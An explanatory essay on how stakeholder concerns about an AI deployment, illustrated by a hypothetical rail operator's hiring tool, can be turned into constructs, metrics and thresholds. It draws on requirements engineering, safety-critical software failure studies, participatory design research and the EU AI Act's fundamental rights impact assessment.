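# Turning stakeholder concerns into evaluation metrics for AI deployments

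## From a worry to a number: the basic ideas

Evaluating an AI deployment means finding out what an AI system does, and how it affects people, in the particular setting where an organisation uses it or plans to. A deployment is the use of a system by real people in one setting, so a language model used in both a hospital and a call centre counts as two deployments. In much published testing, developers examine only the system, by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. People affected by the system often worry about other things, such as whether their work will get harder or who will be blamed when the system makes a mistake. Turning those worries into measurements that an organisation can act on takes several steps, any of which can go wrong.

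Most of the tools come from two older fields. One is social science measurement theory, which deals with things nobody can observe directly, such as trust or intelligence. The other is requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system must achieve. Its practitioners interview future users, watch them work, record what they need, settle conflicts between them and check that a proposed design would meet those needs. The field grew out of software projects that ran late, cost too much or disappointed their users, and van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* traces its research community to the 1990s.

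### A rail operator and its hiring tool

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants help hiring Rail Operations Controllers across 20 regions. The jobs are safety-critical, and recruiters have many applications and little time. A vendor offers a tool that scores and ranks applicants before interview, with a chatbot that recruiters can ask about any candidate. Recruiters may accept a ranking, override it or escalate the case.

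The case is hypothetical. Holmes and her or his colleagues would be the wrong people to cite for how real recruiters behave, and they themselves warn that the example cannot replace observation. Its use is to show how the ideas fit together. They give the operator's people four concerns, and attach to each the name of a property that an evaluation could try to measure:

- whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework for them (productivity)
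- whether employees over-rely on the tool and lose critical skills (over-reliance)
- whether the tool shifts liability onto frontline workers (accountability)
- who consistently benefits, and who takes on new risks (fairness and equity)

A stakeholder is a person or group that makes decisions about the system, uses it, is accountable for it or is affected by it. Here that includes senior managers, recruiters and applicants. A concern is what a stakeholder says matters or might go wrong, in their own words. Most concerns are about a possible harm, which is a loss or injury to people caused by using the system, such as a capable applicant losing a job because of a bad ranking.

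The second concern involves over-reliance, which nobody can count until someone defines it. Over-reliance is a construct, meaning a named and defined property that nobody can observe directly. Writing the definition, with its boundaries, is called systematization. An evaluator might define over-reliance as accepting the tool's ranking of an applicant when the ranking is wrong and the recruiter, working alone, would have got it right. This definition leaves out recruiters who agree with the tool because it is correct. It also leaves out the second half of the concern, the loss of skill, which would need its own definition and probably months of observation.

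The next step, operationalization, links the defined construct to things people can observe and score. An indicator is an observable sign that the construct is present, such as a recruiter leaving a badly misplaced application where the tool put it. A metric is a rule that turns such observations into a number. For example, evaluators could plant wrong rankings in a trial, keep only those that recruiters correct when working without the tool, and compute the share of these that recruiters using the tool leave uncorrected. A threshold is the value of the metric at which a decision changes. The operator might decide in advance to stop the trial if this share exceeds 20% (an invented figure).

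The resulting number is only as good as its validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. If the planted errors are so odd that anyone would spot them, recruiters will score well in the trial but may still miss ordinary mistakes on a busy workday. Partly for this reason, Holmes and colleagues' procedure produces a "context brief" rather than final metrics. This document fixes the constructs and candidate indicators before anyone designs the test.

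### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

An evaluator can follow all these steps and still measure the wrong part of the situation. The distinction that helps most here comes from two software researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who developed it over several papers in the 1990s. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through it using the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance.

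The zoo wants no more entries than payments. This is a requirement, a condition that should hold in the world once the system is in use. The small computer that controls the turnstile cannot act on this requirement directly, because it receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but not when a visitor gets in. It also cannot make anybody pay, since it can only lock and unlock the barrier. A specification states what the system itself must do, using only the signals it receives and the actions it controls.

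Facts about the turnstile close the gap. A visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until the first has gone through, so entries never exceed pushes. A locked barrier does not move. The computer can therefore keep pushes from exceeding coins by locking the barrier in time, and the requirement follows:

entries ≤ pushes (how the turnstile works)

pushes ≤ coins (what the computer ensures)

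so entries ≤ coins (what the zoo wants)

The first line is a domain assumption, a belief about people and surroundings that must be true for the specification to achieve the requirement. If teenagers can climb over the barrier, the assumption is false, and the zoo loses money even if the program is perfect.

In general form, as the textbook *Machine Learning in Production* writes it:

ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ

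The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "entails", so the requirement holds in every situation where the assumptions and the specification both hold. Van Lamsweerde calls an argument of this form a satisfaction argument and requires the statements on the left to be consistent with one another, because contradictory premises entail anything, including the requirement. The finished program must also do what the specification demands. Software engineers have plenty of tools for testing this and give it most of their attention, although *Machine Learning in Production* treats wrong assumptions as the more pressing problem in safety, security and fairness.

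### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Teachers of requirements engineering have used the accident as an example ever since, because part of what went wrong fits the formula closely.

After touchdown, an A320 slows down with the help of ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, and thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust against the direction of travel. Reverse thrust can be catastrophic in flight, so both systems must stay locked in the air but work when the crew selects them on the ground. The aircraft's computers could not directly detect whether it was on the ground, so they relied on the load on the landing gear and the rotation of the wheels.

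The exact rules appear in the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). The spoilers would extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers depended on compression alone. (*Machine Learning in Production* applies the either-or rule to the reversers as well, which simplifies the real design.)

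The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and came in fast. They also banked the aircraft against a crosswind. The right main gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the 2,800-metre runway. The flight recorder shows the left gear touching down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds neither rule was satisfied, so the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. When the systems released, 1,275 metres of wet runway remained. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots.

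In the formula's terms, the specification was to unlock the devices when the load or rotation signals arrived. The domain assumption was that these signals arrive exactly when the aircraft is on the ground. This assumption combines two claims. Nothing in Warsaw contradicted the first, that an aircraft giving the signals is on the ground. The second, that an aircraft on the ground gives the signals, was false for nine seconds. The software met its specification. *Machine Learning in Production* draws the same lesson but words the requirement only as a ban on reverse thrust in the air. That half of the requirement held throughout the accident, while the other half, that the devices unlock when the aircraft is on the ground, failed.

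It is less clear how much the failed assumption contributed to the deaths. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, and listed the braking design and gaps in the operations manual as influences on the crew's actions. Ladkin (1996) reports an analysis by Clive Leyman, an engineer who had worked on the A320's landing gear. Leyman concluded that at the speeds flown the wings produced too much lift for the shock-absorber switches to close, and that the aircraft would probably have overrun the runway even without aquaplaning, the skidding of tyres on a film of water. The accident is therefore a good example of a false assumption, but it doesn't prove that a better one would have prevented the crash.

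Leyman also argued that designers have to depend on pilots to fly an aircraft within its limits. That may be fair, but it is another domain assumption, this one about people. Van Lamsweerde calls assumptions of this kind "expectations", meaning behaviour that the design relies on but the machine cannot enforce. Somebody else may have to enforce it, for example by writing procedures for people to follow.

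### The same gap in AI systems

Both kinds of assumption have failed in AI deployments. *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (Maalej, Pham and Chazette, 2023) describes Google's use in Thai hospitals of a highly accurate model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. About 20% of the images taken there fell short of the quality the developers had assumed in training and testing, and accuracy dropped below its laboratory level, though the laboratory result may have been correct for good photographs. The system also disrupted the nurses' work.

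For the rail operator, one requirement behind the second concern could be that no capable applicant misses an interview because the tool ranked them wrongly. A matching specification might say that, given an application and a job profile, the tool must produce a ranking that agrees closely with the judgement of an expert panel. The vendor can check this with a benchmark by collecting old applications, having experts rank them and comparing the lists. But agreement will never be perfect, so the requirement holds only if recruiters notice and correct the bad rankings. No benchmark of the tool alone tests that assumption, and the example gives reasons to doubt it. Holmes and colleagues describe high volumes, little insight into how the system reaches its scores and an emerging habit of trusting the top-ranked applicants. The ranking also determines which applications recruiters see first, so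 they may never reconsider a good applicant far down the list.

The formula as it stands treats a requirement as either met or not met, but a ranking tool is right only some of the time. A realistic requirement would allow a few failures, and van Lamsweerde concedes that satisfaction arguments become much more complicated once requirements take the form "in at least X% of cases". An example with invented numbers still shows why the recruiters' checking matters. Suppose the tool wrongly places 50 capable applicants below the interview line, and attentive recruiters correct 40 of these errors, so ten applicants miss out. The vendor then ships a better version that makes only 25 such errors. Recruiters have come to trust the tool, so they check less and correct only five. Now 20 applicants miss out, twice as many as before, even though the benchmark shows half as many errors.

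The other concerns split in the same way. The entries in this table are illustrations of where the line might fall.

| Concern | What a test of the tool alone can check | What must also be true of people |
|---|---|---|
| Rework | How fast the tool ranks a batch of applications | Recruiters do not spend the saved time redoing its work |
| Over-reliance and lost skills | How often its rankings agree with an expert panel | Recruiters notice wrong rankings and stay able to judge without the tool |
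| Liability shifted to frontline staff | Whether it records every ranking and override | Managers blame recruiters only for errors they had the time and information to catch |
| Who gains and who bears new risks | Whether equally capable applicants from different groups rank alike | Recruiters correct errors as readily for one group as for another |

An operator that doubts an assumption in the right-hand column can change the work, for instance by having recruiters read each application before they see its rank. It can also settle for a weaker requirement and say so openly, or it can measure the assumption. The sample brief by Holmes and colleagues lists the facts that the operator would need for that measurement and does not yet have: how often recruiters override the tool and in which direction, whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application, and whether anyone records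 the overrides.

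## What accidents and defects in safety-critical software show about missing requirements

The rail operator at least knows that it has no figures on overrides. If nobody has thought of a harm, nobody writes a test for it. Engineers who build spacecraft, aircraft and industrial control systems have had this problem for decades. Failures in these systems are expensive and sometimes fatal, and investigators have searched the records to find where the mistakes began. Much of this evidence is old and the samples are small, but it gives some idea of how often a serious failure starts with a requirement that nobody wrote down.

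### Voyager and Galileo

In 1993, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published a study of 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Engineers had found the errors during integration and system testing, when teams run separately built parts together. According to The Morning Paper's 2017 blog summary of the study, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors were safety-related, meaning that they had "potentially significant or catastrophic effects". These 209 errors made up just over half of the total. Lutz wanted to know why such serious errors had lasted until so late a stage.

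Lutz traced each error from the program fault (what is wrong in the software) to the human error that produced it, and then to the flaw in the working process that made the human error likely. The program faults fell into four types. Behavioural faults, in which the software has the function but performs it wrongly, made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. An operating fault is a missing operation, often a check that incoming data are reasonable. A conditional fault is nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit, as a badly chosen cut-off score for interviews would be. Of the conditional faults, 73% were safety-related. An interface fault is a wrong interaction with another component.

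Further back, the four types reduced to two main stories.

| Step | Interface faults | Behavioural, operating and conditional faults |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Misunderstanding between the developers and another team, often the systems engineers | Failure to recognise or understand a requirement |
| Process flaw | Nobody documented how the hardware behaves, or passed on the interface specification | Nobody identified the requirement, or the specification was imprecise |

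Some of the 209 safety-related errors came from failing to recognise requirements, and missing requirements played a part in nearly half of those. The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, and seldom from poor communication within one. For example, a hardware engineer may know that a sensor gives meaningless readings for its first second after power-up, but never mention it because every hardware engineer knows that, and the programmer has no reason to ask.

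Lutz's figures come from only two spacecraft projects, and they probably overstate the role of requirements in software errors generally. Programmers normally test each part against its own specification before integration, which removes many plain coding mistakes, so the errors found later are disproportionately ones that such tests cannot catch. This bias matters less to an evaluator, who is interested in exactly those errors. Lutz also found that the safety-related errors tended to start in inadequate requirements, while the others started more often in design. Both groups were found at the same stage, so late discovery alone would not explain the difference.

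Takeshi Nakajo and Hitoshi Kume examined case histories of software errors in 1991, and It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022) summarises their findings. Two major patterns of error came from misunderstood hardware or software interfaces, and two more from misconceptions about what the system or one of its modules was supposed to do. Structured analysis and design, a family of methods that break a system down into diagrams of its functions and data, helped with the interfaces but not with the misconceptions. Careful documentation therefore seems to do little to correct a wrong idea of what people need.

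### Thirty-four control-system incidents

The errors Lutz studied never hurt anyone. For failures in operation, engineers often quote figures from *Out of control* (2003), a booklet by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator of workplace safety. It covers incidents involving industrial control systems, the equipment that runs machinery and plant. The shares below come from a trade-press notice of the booklet, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, and the counts are calculated from those shares and the total of 34 incidents.

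| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

On these figures, about two-thirds of the failures originated before the system was switched on. The 20% from later changes also matters for AI tools, because a vendor can replace the model behind a tool without the customer doing anything.

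O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, part of the casebook *What Went Wrong?*, includes an example of an inadequate specification. A plant relied on its water supply for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and an alternative supply became available. When somebody shut off the supply by mistake, water trapped in the line kept the pressure up and the alarm didn't sound. The requirement was a warning whenever the water was unavailable. The specified low-pressure alarm would meet that requirement only if losing the supply always lowered the pressure.

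Evaluators can make this mistake with a metric. The rail operator might, for example, treat a low override rate as a sign that the tool's rankings are good. But recruiters who have stopped checking the rankings also produce a low override rate, so the figure would look reassuring in the situation the operator's employees were worried about.

The HSE percentages are weaker evidence than their frequent use suggests. HSE attributed 15 of 34 incidents to specification failures, and even if it had drawn the 34 at random, a 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 29% to 61%. The sample was probably not random, because the booklet aims to raise awareness with cases in which people could have prevented obvious defects. The analysis also dates from the first edition of 1995. HSE left it unchanged in 2003 and maintains that the findings still apply, but it added no new incidents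 that could test this.

Another difficulty with the category of missing requirements is that, after almost any accident, an investigator can write a requirement that would have ruled it out and then report that the specification lacked that requirement.

### Fifty-five failures seen in hindsight

The same difficulty is explicit in a more recent NASA dataset. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace and the rest medical or commercial. The NASA teams judged that adding some code could have averted the problem in 40% of cases. Only ten incidents, or 18%, came from traditional programming mistakes, and none came from the choice of programming language, compiler or operating system.

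The 40% figure is for missing code, which is not quite the same as missing requirements, so it does not directly confirm Lutz and HSE. A NASA bulletin on the same data (2023) counts missing requirements as missing code, but also missing capabilities and an inability to handle unanticipated situations. Prokop doubts that it is fair to blame the requirements for all of it. When the F-22 fighter crossed the International Date Line on its first deployment in 2007, its computers crashed and it lost navigation and communication. Somebody could have required all calculations to allow for the date line, but Prokop thinks requirements in practice are never that detailed, and that such an error might be easier to find by testing the aircraft the way its crew will fly it.

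The teams also classed 16% of the problems as "unknown-unknowns", meaning that nobody could have discovered them in advance with reasonable effort. Prokop calls this judgement highly subjective. For example, the teams counted the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software responded to faulty sensor input in two crashes that killed 346 people, as an unknown-unknown. Yet in her 1993 guidelines Lutz had already recommended requirements for checking whether input is valid and for how software should behave in unexpected conditions. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues begin *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* by asking whether engineers have specified a response to out-of-range values for every input. A different team could reasonably have classed the 737 MAX as a well-known type of omission.

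The causes an analyst names also depend on how far back the analysis goes. Prokop stops at what the software did and leaves the root cause to others. Lutz goes further back, to communication between teams. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, studied several spacecraft accidents and listed poor or missing specifications alongside complacency, diffuse responsibility and poor information flow. All three could name different causes for the same accident without contradicting one another.

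The wider literature on defects is less uniform than the spacecraft studies. Walia and Carver (2009) selected 149 papers from software engineering and psychology for *A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors*. Communication problems recur in the studies they describe, and account for the most defects in one of them. But in another, an analysis of 28 bugs in terminal software, more than half of the 23 causes involved carelessness by the designers. Walia and Carver also repeat a warning from earlier empirical work that classifying faults is subjective, especially in the requirements phase.

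None of these collections includes the projects that went well. Many successful spacecraft presumably flew with requirements missing, and without a count of them nobody can calculate how much a missing requirement raises the chance of an accident. The evidence does support the more modest claim that in several samples, gathered by different people for different purposes, a large share of the serious failures began with something the developers did not know they had to provide for.

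### What carries over to AI evaluation

Regardless of the percentages, a test suite has the same gaps as the requirements it is based on. Prokop asks how engineers can discover what is absent if they test software only against its requirements and only where code exists. Learned models have the same problem because it comes from the tests, not the system being tested.

Suppose nobody at the rail operator thinks of applicants who gained their experience on foreign railways. The fairness test compares men with women and older applicants with younger ones, and the tool passes. But the tool also ranks the foreign-trained controllers near the bottom because it does not recognise their employers. Running the same comparisons on another 10,000 applications would make the reported figures more precise but would not reveal this problem.

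Hiring a second evaluator may not help much either. Prokop cites an experiment by Susan Brilliant, John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers wrote several programs from one specification. The programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Prokop concludes that a backup system should start from different requirements, and that its developers should keep it separate through testing as well. By the same reasoning, an outside auditor who works from the vendor's list of risks offers a weaker check than one who goes back to the recruiters and applicants to draw up a new list.

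Lutz's result on communication between teams probably applies here too, since an AI deployment often adds a boundary between companies to the boundaries inside each one. If the tool gives an applicant a score of 70, the vendor may mean that the applicant did better than 70% of the others, while a recruiter reads it as a 70% chance of doing the job well, even though neither has made a mistake within their own team. The checklist by Jaffe and colleagues is also easy to adapt. It includes the question of whether engineers have specified what happens when an expected input never arrives. For the operator, the missing input could be a reply to a case that a recruiter escalated, if none comes before the interview list closes.

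Prokop recommends "off-nominal" testing, which means trying unusual conditions and random inputs that no requirement mentions. Testers can do this with a hiring tool, but they need a way to judge its answers before they can benefit from unusual inputs. In 85% of Prokop's incidents the software produced wrong output, and in only 15% did it stop or produce no output. A simple timer can detect missing output, but somebody has to recognise wrong output. In aerospace, the loss of a vehicle often reveals the error. When a hiring tool wrongly denies a capable applicant an interview, the operator may never learn of the error.

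The percentages should not be applied to AI systems. They describe engineered systems, most of which run conventional software, where somebody had to write an instruction for each situation. "Absence of code" has no clear counterpart in a language model, which gives some answer to any application, however odd. Data on conventional software therefore cannot show whether missing requirements account for a smaller or larger share of AI failures than of spacecraft failures. The share could be smaller, because a model may do well in cases that nobody specified and fail at what its developers plainly asked for. It could be larger, because a company that buys a general-purpose tool may write down far fewer requirements than spacecraft engineers do.

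The repair is also less certain. Once engineers knew about the date line, they could add the missing calculation and check it. A vendor who learns that the tool misjudges foreign experience can retrain the model or change its instructions, but must test again to see whether this worked and whether something else got worse. Even with conventional software, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers go on discovering requirements after deployment.

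Perhaps the largest difference is that stakeholders in an AI deployment may disagree about what is required. Nobody on the Galileo project wanted the spacecraft to fail, so when someone pointed out a missing safety requirement, the rest of the team had good reason to accept it. In hiring, an applicant may think it obvious that the operator should explain every rejection, while a manager considers this an unaffordable extra. Whether that requirement counts as missing then depends on which of them the evaluator asks.

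## Whom to ask, and what the rules require

The choice of whom to ask limits everything that follows, and engineers have little tested advice on making it. In *A systematic literature review of stakeholder identification methods in requirements elicitation*, Pacheco and Garcia (2012) selected 47 studies from nearly a thousand references, and 40 of the 47 described a way to identify stakeholders. Six only listed kinds of people, such as customers, suppliers and maintenance staff. Another 23 also looked at how people interact with one another and with the system, and 11 assessed people by their interests in the project or by their skills. The methods had no common framework, and some gave no way to tell when a list is long enough.

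Pacheco and Garcia suspect that teams identify stakeholders badly because the task looks obvious. Teams count only the direct users, the clients and the developers. They may also turn to sources that are easier to reach and less likely to disagree. Only two of the 47 studies dealt with the consequences of a wrong list of stakeholders, and most of the studies' proposals had not been validated. Presumably, leaving out a group leaves out its requirements, and including people with no stake adds unnecessary ones. How much a better list improves the finished system is still unknown.

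### Building the list

A sensible start is to identify who decides whether to use the system, who uses it, who is accountable for the results, and who is affected by them. One person can hold several of these roles. The last group is usually the largest and gets the least thought.

The evaluator can then trace the work that leads into the system and the work that follows from it. Fifteen of the studies that Pacheco and Garcia reviewed use a context diagram for this, which shows the system as a single box along with everyone who gives it something or receives something from it. For a hiring tool, the evaluator would trace one application back to the person who wrote the job advertisement and forward to the control room where the successful applicant will work.

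Eight other studies pick one principal stakeholder and examine the people around that person. A simple way to do this is snowball sampling, which means ending every interview by asking who else the evaluator should talk to. Its weakness is that people name people they know. Recruiters will suggest other recruiters, and perhaps a union representative, but few of them keep in touch with applicants they turned down. It helps to start separate chains of interviews with, for example, a recruiter, a jobseekers' organisation and a passenger group.

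The rail operator would probably think of asking its managers, recruiters, lawyers and IT staff, and the vendor. The table gives illustrative examples of people it would be likely to miss.

| Group | How an evaluator would find them | What they might know |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | Following an application that fails | Experience that the tool had no way to recognise |
| People who gave up while applying | Following the work back to the application form | What put them off |
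| Controllers already in the job | Following a successful applicant to the control room | Whether new colleagues cope under pressure |
| Trainers who qualify new controllers | Asking controllers who else sees weak recruits | Faults that no application reveals |
| Train crews and passengers | Following a controller's decisions out to the railway | What a bad decision, or an unfilled post, costs them |

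Rejected applicants are easy to miss because they leave the process when the tool harms them. They are also the most likely to raise the problem with foreign railway experience, although they may not know why the operator turned them down. Passengers don't use the tool, but they depend on the people it helps to select. Their interests can also conflict with those of applicants. For example, a passenger may prefer the operator to reject ten doubtful candidates rather than hire one who can't do the job.

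The evaluator can't interview everyone, so they need a rule for when to stop. One option is to stop after five interviews in a row reveal no new group or harm. Five is arbitrary, but writing it down beforehand makes it harder to stop just because the deadline is close.

Setting priorities is more contentious. Pacheco and Garcia suggest, as further research, assessing people's influence on a project, along with their knowledge and characteristics, to decide which requirements come first. This may suit a product whose customers can switch to another. For a hiring tool, it would put rejected applicants' requirements last because they have no influence on the project. If the aim is to find harms, it makes more sense to start with the people who could lose the most and can do the least about it.

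### Better criteria, or a right to a say

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish two reasons to ask people about a system that affects them. The instrumental reason is that participation leads to better results, which for an evaluator means a list of criteria with fewer gaps. The normative reason is that including the people a system may affect is the right thing to do, whether or not it improves anything.

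The instrumental and normative reasons lead to different decisions once the interviews stop producing anything new. If the first 20 rejected applicants have covered all the harms that the next 20 would mention, there is no instrumental reason to continue. The normative reason still applies because interviews alone were never enough to satisfy it, and someone with a right to a say can still ask who chose the threshold. People may also disagree about the instrumental reason, since a "better" result could be one that serves applicants or one that brings the organisation more profit or legitimacy.

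Delgado and colleagues condensed nine traditions of participation, from workplace design to deliberative democracy, into four dimensions: why participation is needed, what is open to discussion, who is involved and what form it takes. On each dimension, people's power can increase from being consulted to being included, collaborating and finally owning the process. They used this scheme to classify 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design AI systems.

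| Dimension | What the 80 projects did |
|---|---|
| Why | All aimed to improve the user experience; 8 involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose |
| What is on the table | All took input on the user interface; 8 took input on the model, its objective or its decision thresholds; none let people rule out AI |
| Who | Project leaders chose the participants in 74 |
| What form | 68 collected preferences or values, for example through surveys and interviews, and 57 of those met participants only once |

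The second row is the most discouraging for turning concerns into metrics, because objectives and thresholds determine which errors a system makes, and nine in ten projects did not open them to participants. The finding that no participants could rule out AI is weaker than it looks, since a project that dropped AI would be unlikely to appear in a collection of AI projects, as Delgado and colleagues more or less point out. The counts also depend on what researchers chose to write up, and they concern design, not evaluation. Still, these researchers were interested enough in participation to publish on it, so ordinary commercial deployments probably do less.

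### When consultation changes nothing

The idea of grading participation by how much power people have goes back to Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 described a "ladder" of citizen participation in American urban renewal, anti-poverty and Model Cities programmes. Arnstein did not count the bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because people may speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. People share in decisions or make them only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

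The rail operator informs applicants if it tells them that software will rank them, and consults them if it surveys them about fairness. It would be in partnership with them, at least on that decision, if it could not raise the 20% limit on uncorrected errors (the invented figure from the first section) without the agreement of a panel that includes their representatives. Most of the 80 projects were roughly at the level of consultation.

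Two papers that Delgado and colleagues cite criticise participatory AI on these grounds. In 2020, Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warned that participation can be extractive, taking people's time and knowledge for ends they don't share. Abeba Birhane and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that an organisation can include people in a group without their participating in anything. The worry is that consultation makes a decision look legitimate even when the consultation had no effect on it. The operator could report that it had listened to 40 applicants even if it had fixed the constructs, the metric and the threshold before hearing from any of them.

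Some of the 12 researchers and practitioners whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed disagreed. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that two hours were better than none. Delgado and colleagues reply that a little participation can be worse than none, for example when it replaces something more serious. Neither side offers measurements of outcomes, so the disagreement is a matter of judgement. An organisation can at least let others check whether the criticism applies to it by writing down which decisions are still open before the interviews, and publishing afterwards what changed and which requests it refused. If no decisions were open, it should call the exercise research rather than participation.

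### Cost, scale and stand-ins

The usual objection is that deeper involvement takes too many resources. Delgado and colleagues heard this from people in companies, universities and the public sector. Management targets left little room for it, and long relationships with a community did not fit into a university semester. One interviewee said their team had started with the people it could easily contact, and admitted that this left out the groups the project was meant to benefit. Pacheco and Garcia had suspected something similar of software teams a decade earlier.

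How hard it is to interview stakeholders depends largely on who is doing it. Suppose the rail operator interviews four people from each of ten groups, and each interview takes five hours to arrange, hold and write up. That comes to 200 hours, or five weeks' work for one person (all figures are invented). An employer of 1,000 people can manage this once but might object to repeating it every time the vendor changes the model. The vendor has a harder problem, because it may sell to hundreds of employers whose applicants have little in common. A company that builds a general-purpose language model cannot even list the people its model will affect. The argument from scale is therefore strong for general-purpose models but fairly weak for a single deployment, where the groups are limited and somebody on site can find them.

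Recent policy documents cite cost on both sides of the argument. In a statement on the EU's AI Act, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) argued that consulting such institutions on the official assessment questionnaire could make the process more cost-effective, because they already hold information about the people affected. EU lawmakers gave more weight to the burden on companies. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, describes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attributes it to late standards and late preparations by national authorities. Neither document estimates the cost of consulting anyone, so they are evidence only of how much weight cost carries in the argument.

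Teams that cannot reach stakeholders often use stand-ins. Delgado and colleagues found teachers playing children, actors playing patients, and technology employees speaking for a demographic group they belonged to. In other projects, user researchers talked to participants on behalf of the engineers, one of whom said they "hardly got to talk to them at all". Some teams trained a model on each person's choices and used its predictions as that person's votes. This method assumes that preferences don't change, but in one such project many people had changed their priorities by the end.

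Stand-ins can help draw up a first list of harms. Recruiters can describe what applicants complain about, but they meet mainly the applicants who reach an interview, so they know least about the people a bad ranking hurts most. It also matters whether a group chose the person who speaks for it. Controllers who feel misrepresented by their elected union representative can vote for another one, whereas applicants cannot replace a recruiter who speaks for them. If the reason for asking applicants is normative, even accurate answers from a recruiter are no substitute for asking them.

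### What the EU's AI Act requires

An organisation that doubts all this may still want to know what the law demands. In the EU the main provision is Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. It covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, as well as any deployer that uses AI for certain credit or insurance decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must describe:

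- the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

A list of stakeholders and their concerns would go under the third and fourth items. The article does not require the deployer to speak to any of these people, or to turn a risk into a construct, a metric or a threshold. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, recounts that the Commission's original proposal did not contain the duty this article imposes, that the European Parliament added it and that member states objected. Critics of the final version complained that it did not require meaningful engagement with stakeholders.

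The preamble includes a weaker form of consultation. Under the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, including representatives of the groups likely to be affected. A recital explains a law but does not create a duty by itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes a little further. Under Article 35, an organisation that must assess the impact of processing personal data must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, again "where appropriate". The 2026 amendment lets deployers copy relevant parts of that assessment into the new one or refer to them, so interviews done for data protection could serve both assessments.

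The amendment also moved the obligations for AI used in employment, among other systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. A publicly owned rail operator in the EU would probably have to assess its hiring tool from that later date. If the operator had put the tool into service before then, the Act would apply to it only after a significant change to its design. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The operator's lawyers would need to determine whether it counts as a public authority.

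Another provision, which matters more for the quality of the list, lets a deployer in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the vendor. This saves work, but a gap in the vendor's list can pass to every customer who reuses it.

Guidance may fill in some of these details. The European Commission is inviting comments on the questionnaire that deployers will have to submit to the authorities (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory version of the fundamental rights impact assessment. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), a note for EU-funded researchers, has a section on participation. The Commission published the note, but it is not official guidance.

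There is less guidance on measurement. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for the same kind of researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights. The ban on averaging is sensible because mild effects on some rights could otherwise obscure a serious effect on another. But a "high" rating is still a judgement, and two assessors could disagree about it without either having observed anything. Technical standards might eventually supply firmer criteria. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one published standard so far, on how AI providers manage quality.

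### Standards and American guidance

ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard on AI impact assessment, advises organisations on how to identify the people a system affects, directly or indirectly, and record the benefits and harms. It also advises them to set thresholds for classifying uses as sensitive or restricted, but not for how well a system must perform. The whole document is guidance, so an organisation can follow it without consulting anyone.

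The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first published in 2023, is also voluntary but deals more directly with measurement. It recommends that organisations choose metrics for their most significant risks and document the risks they cannot or will not measure. It also recommends consulting affected communities as the organisation's risk tolerance requires, and each organisation sets that tolerance itself.

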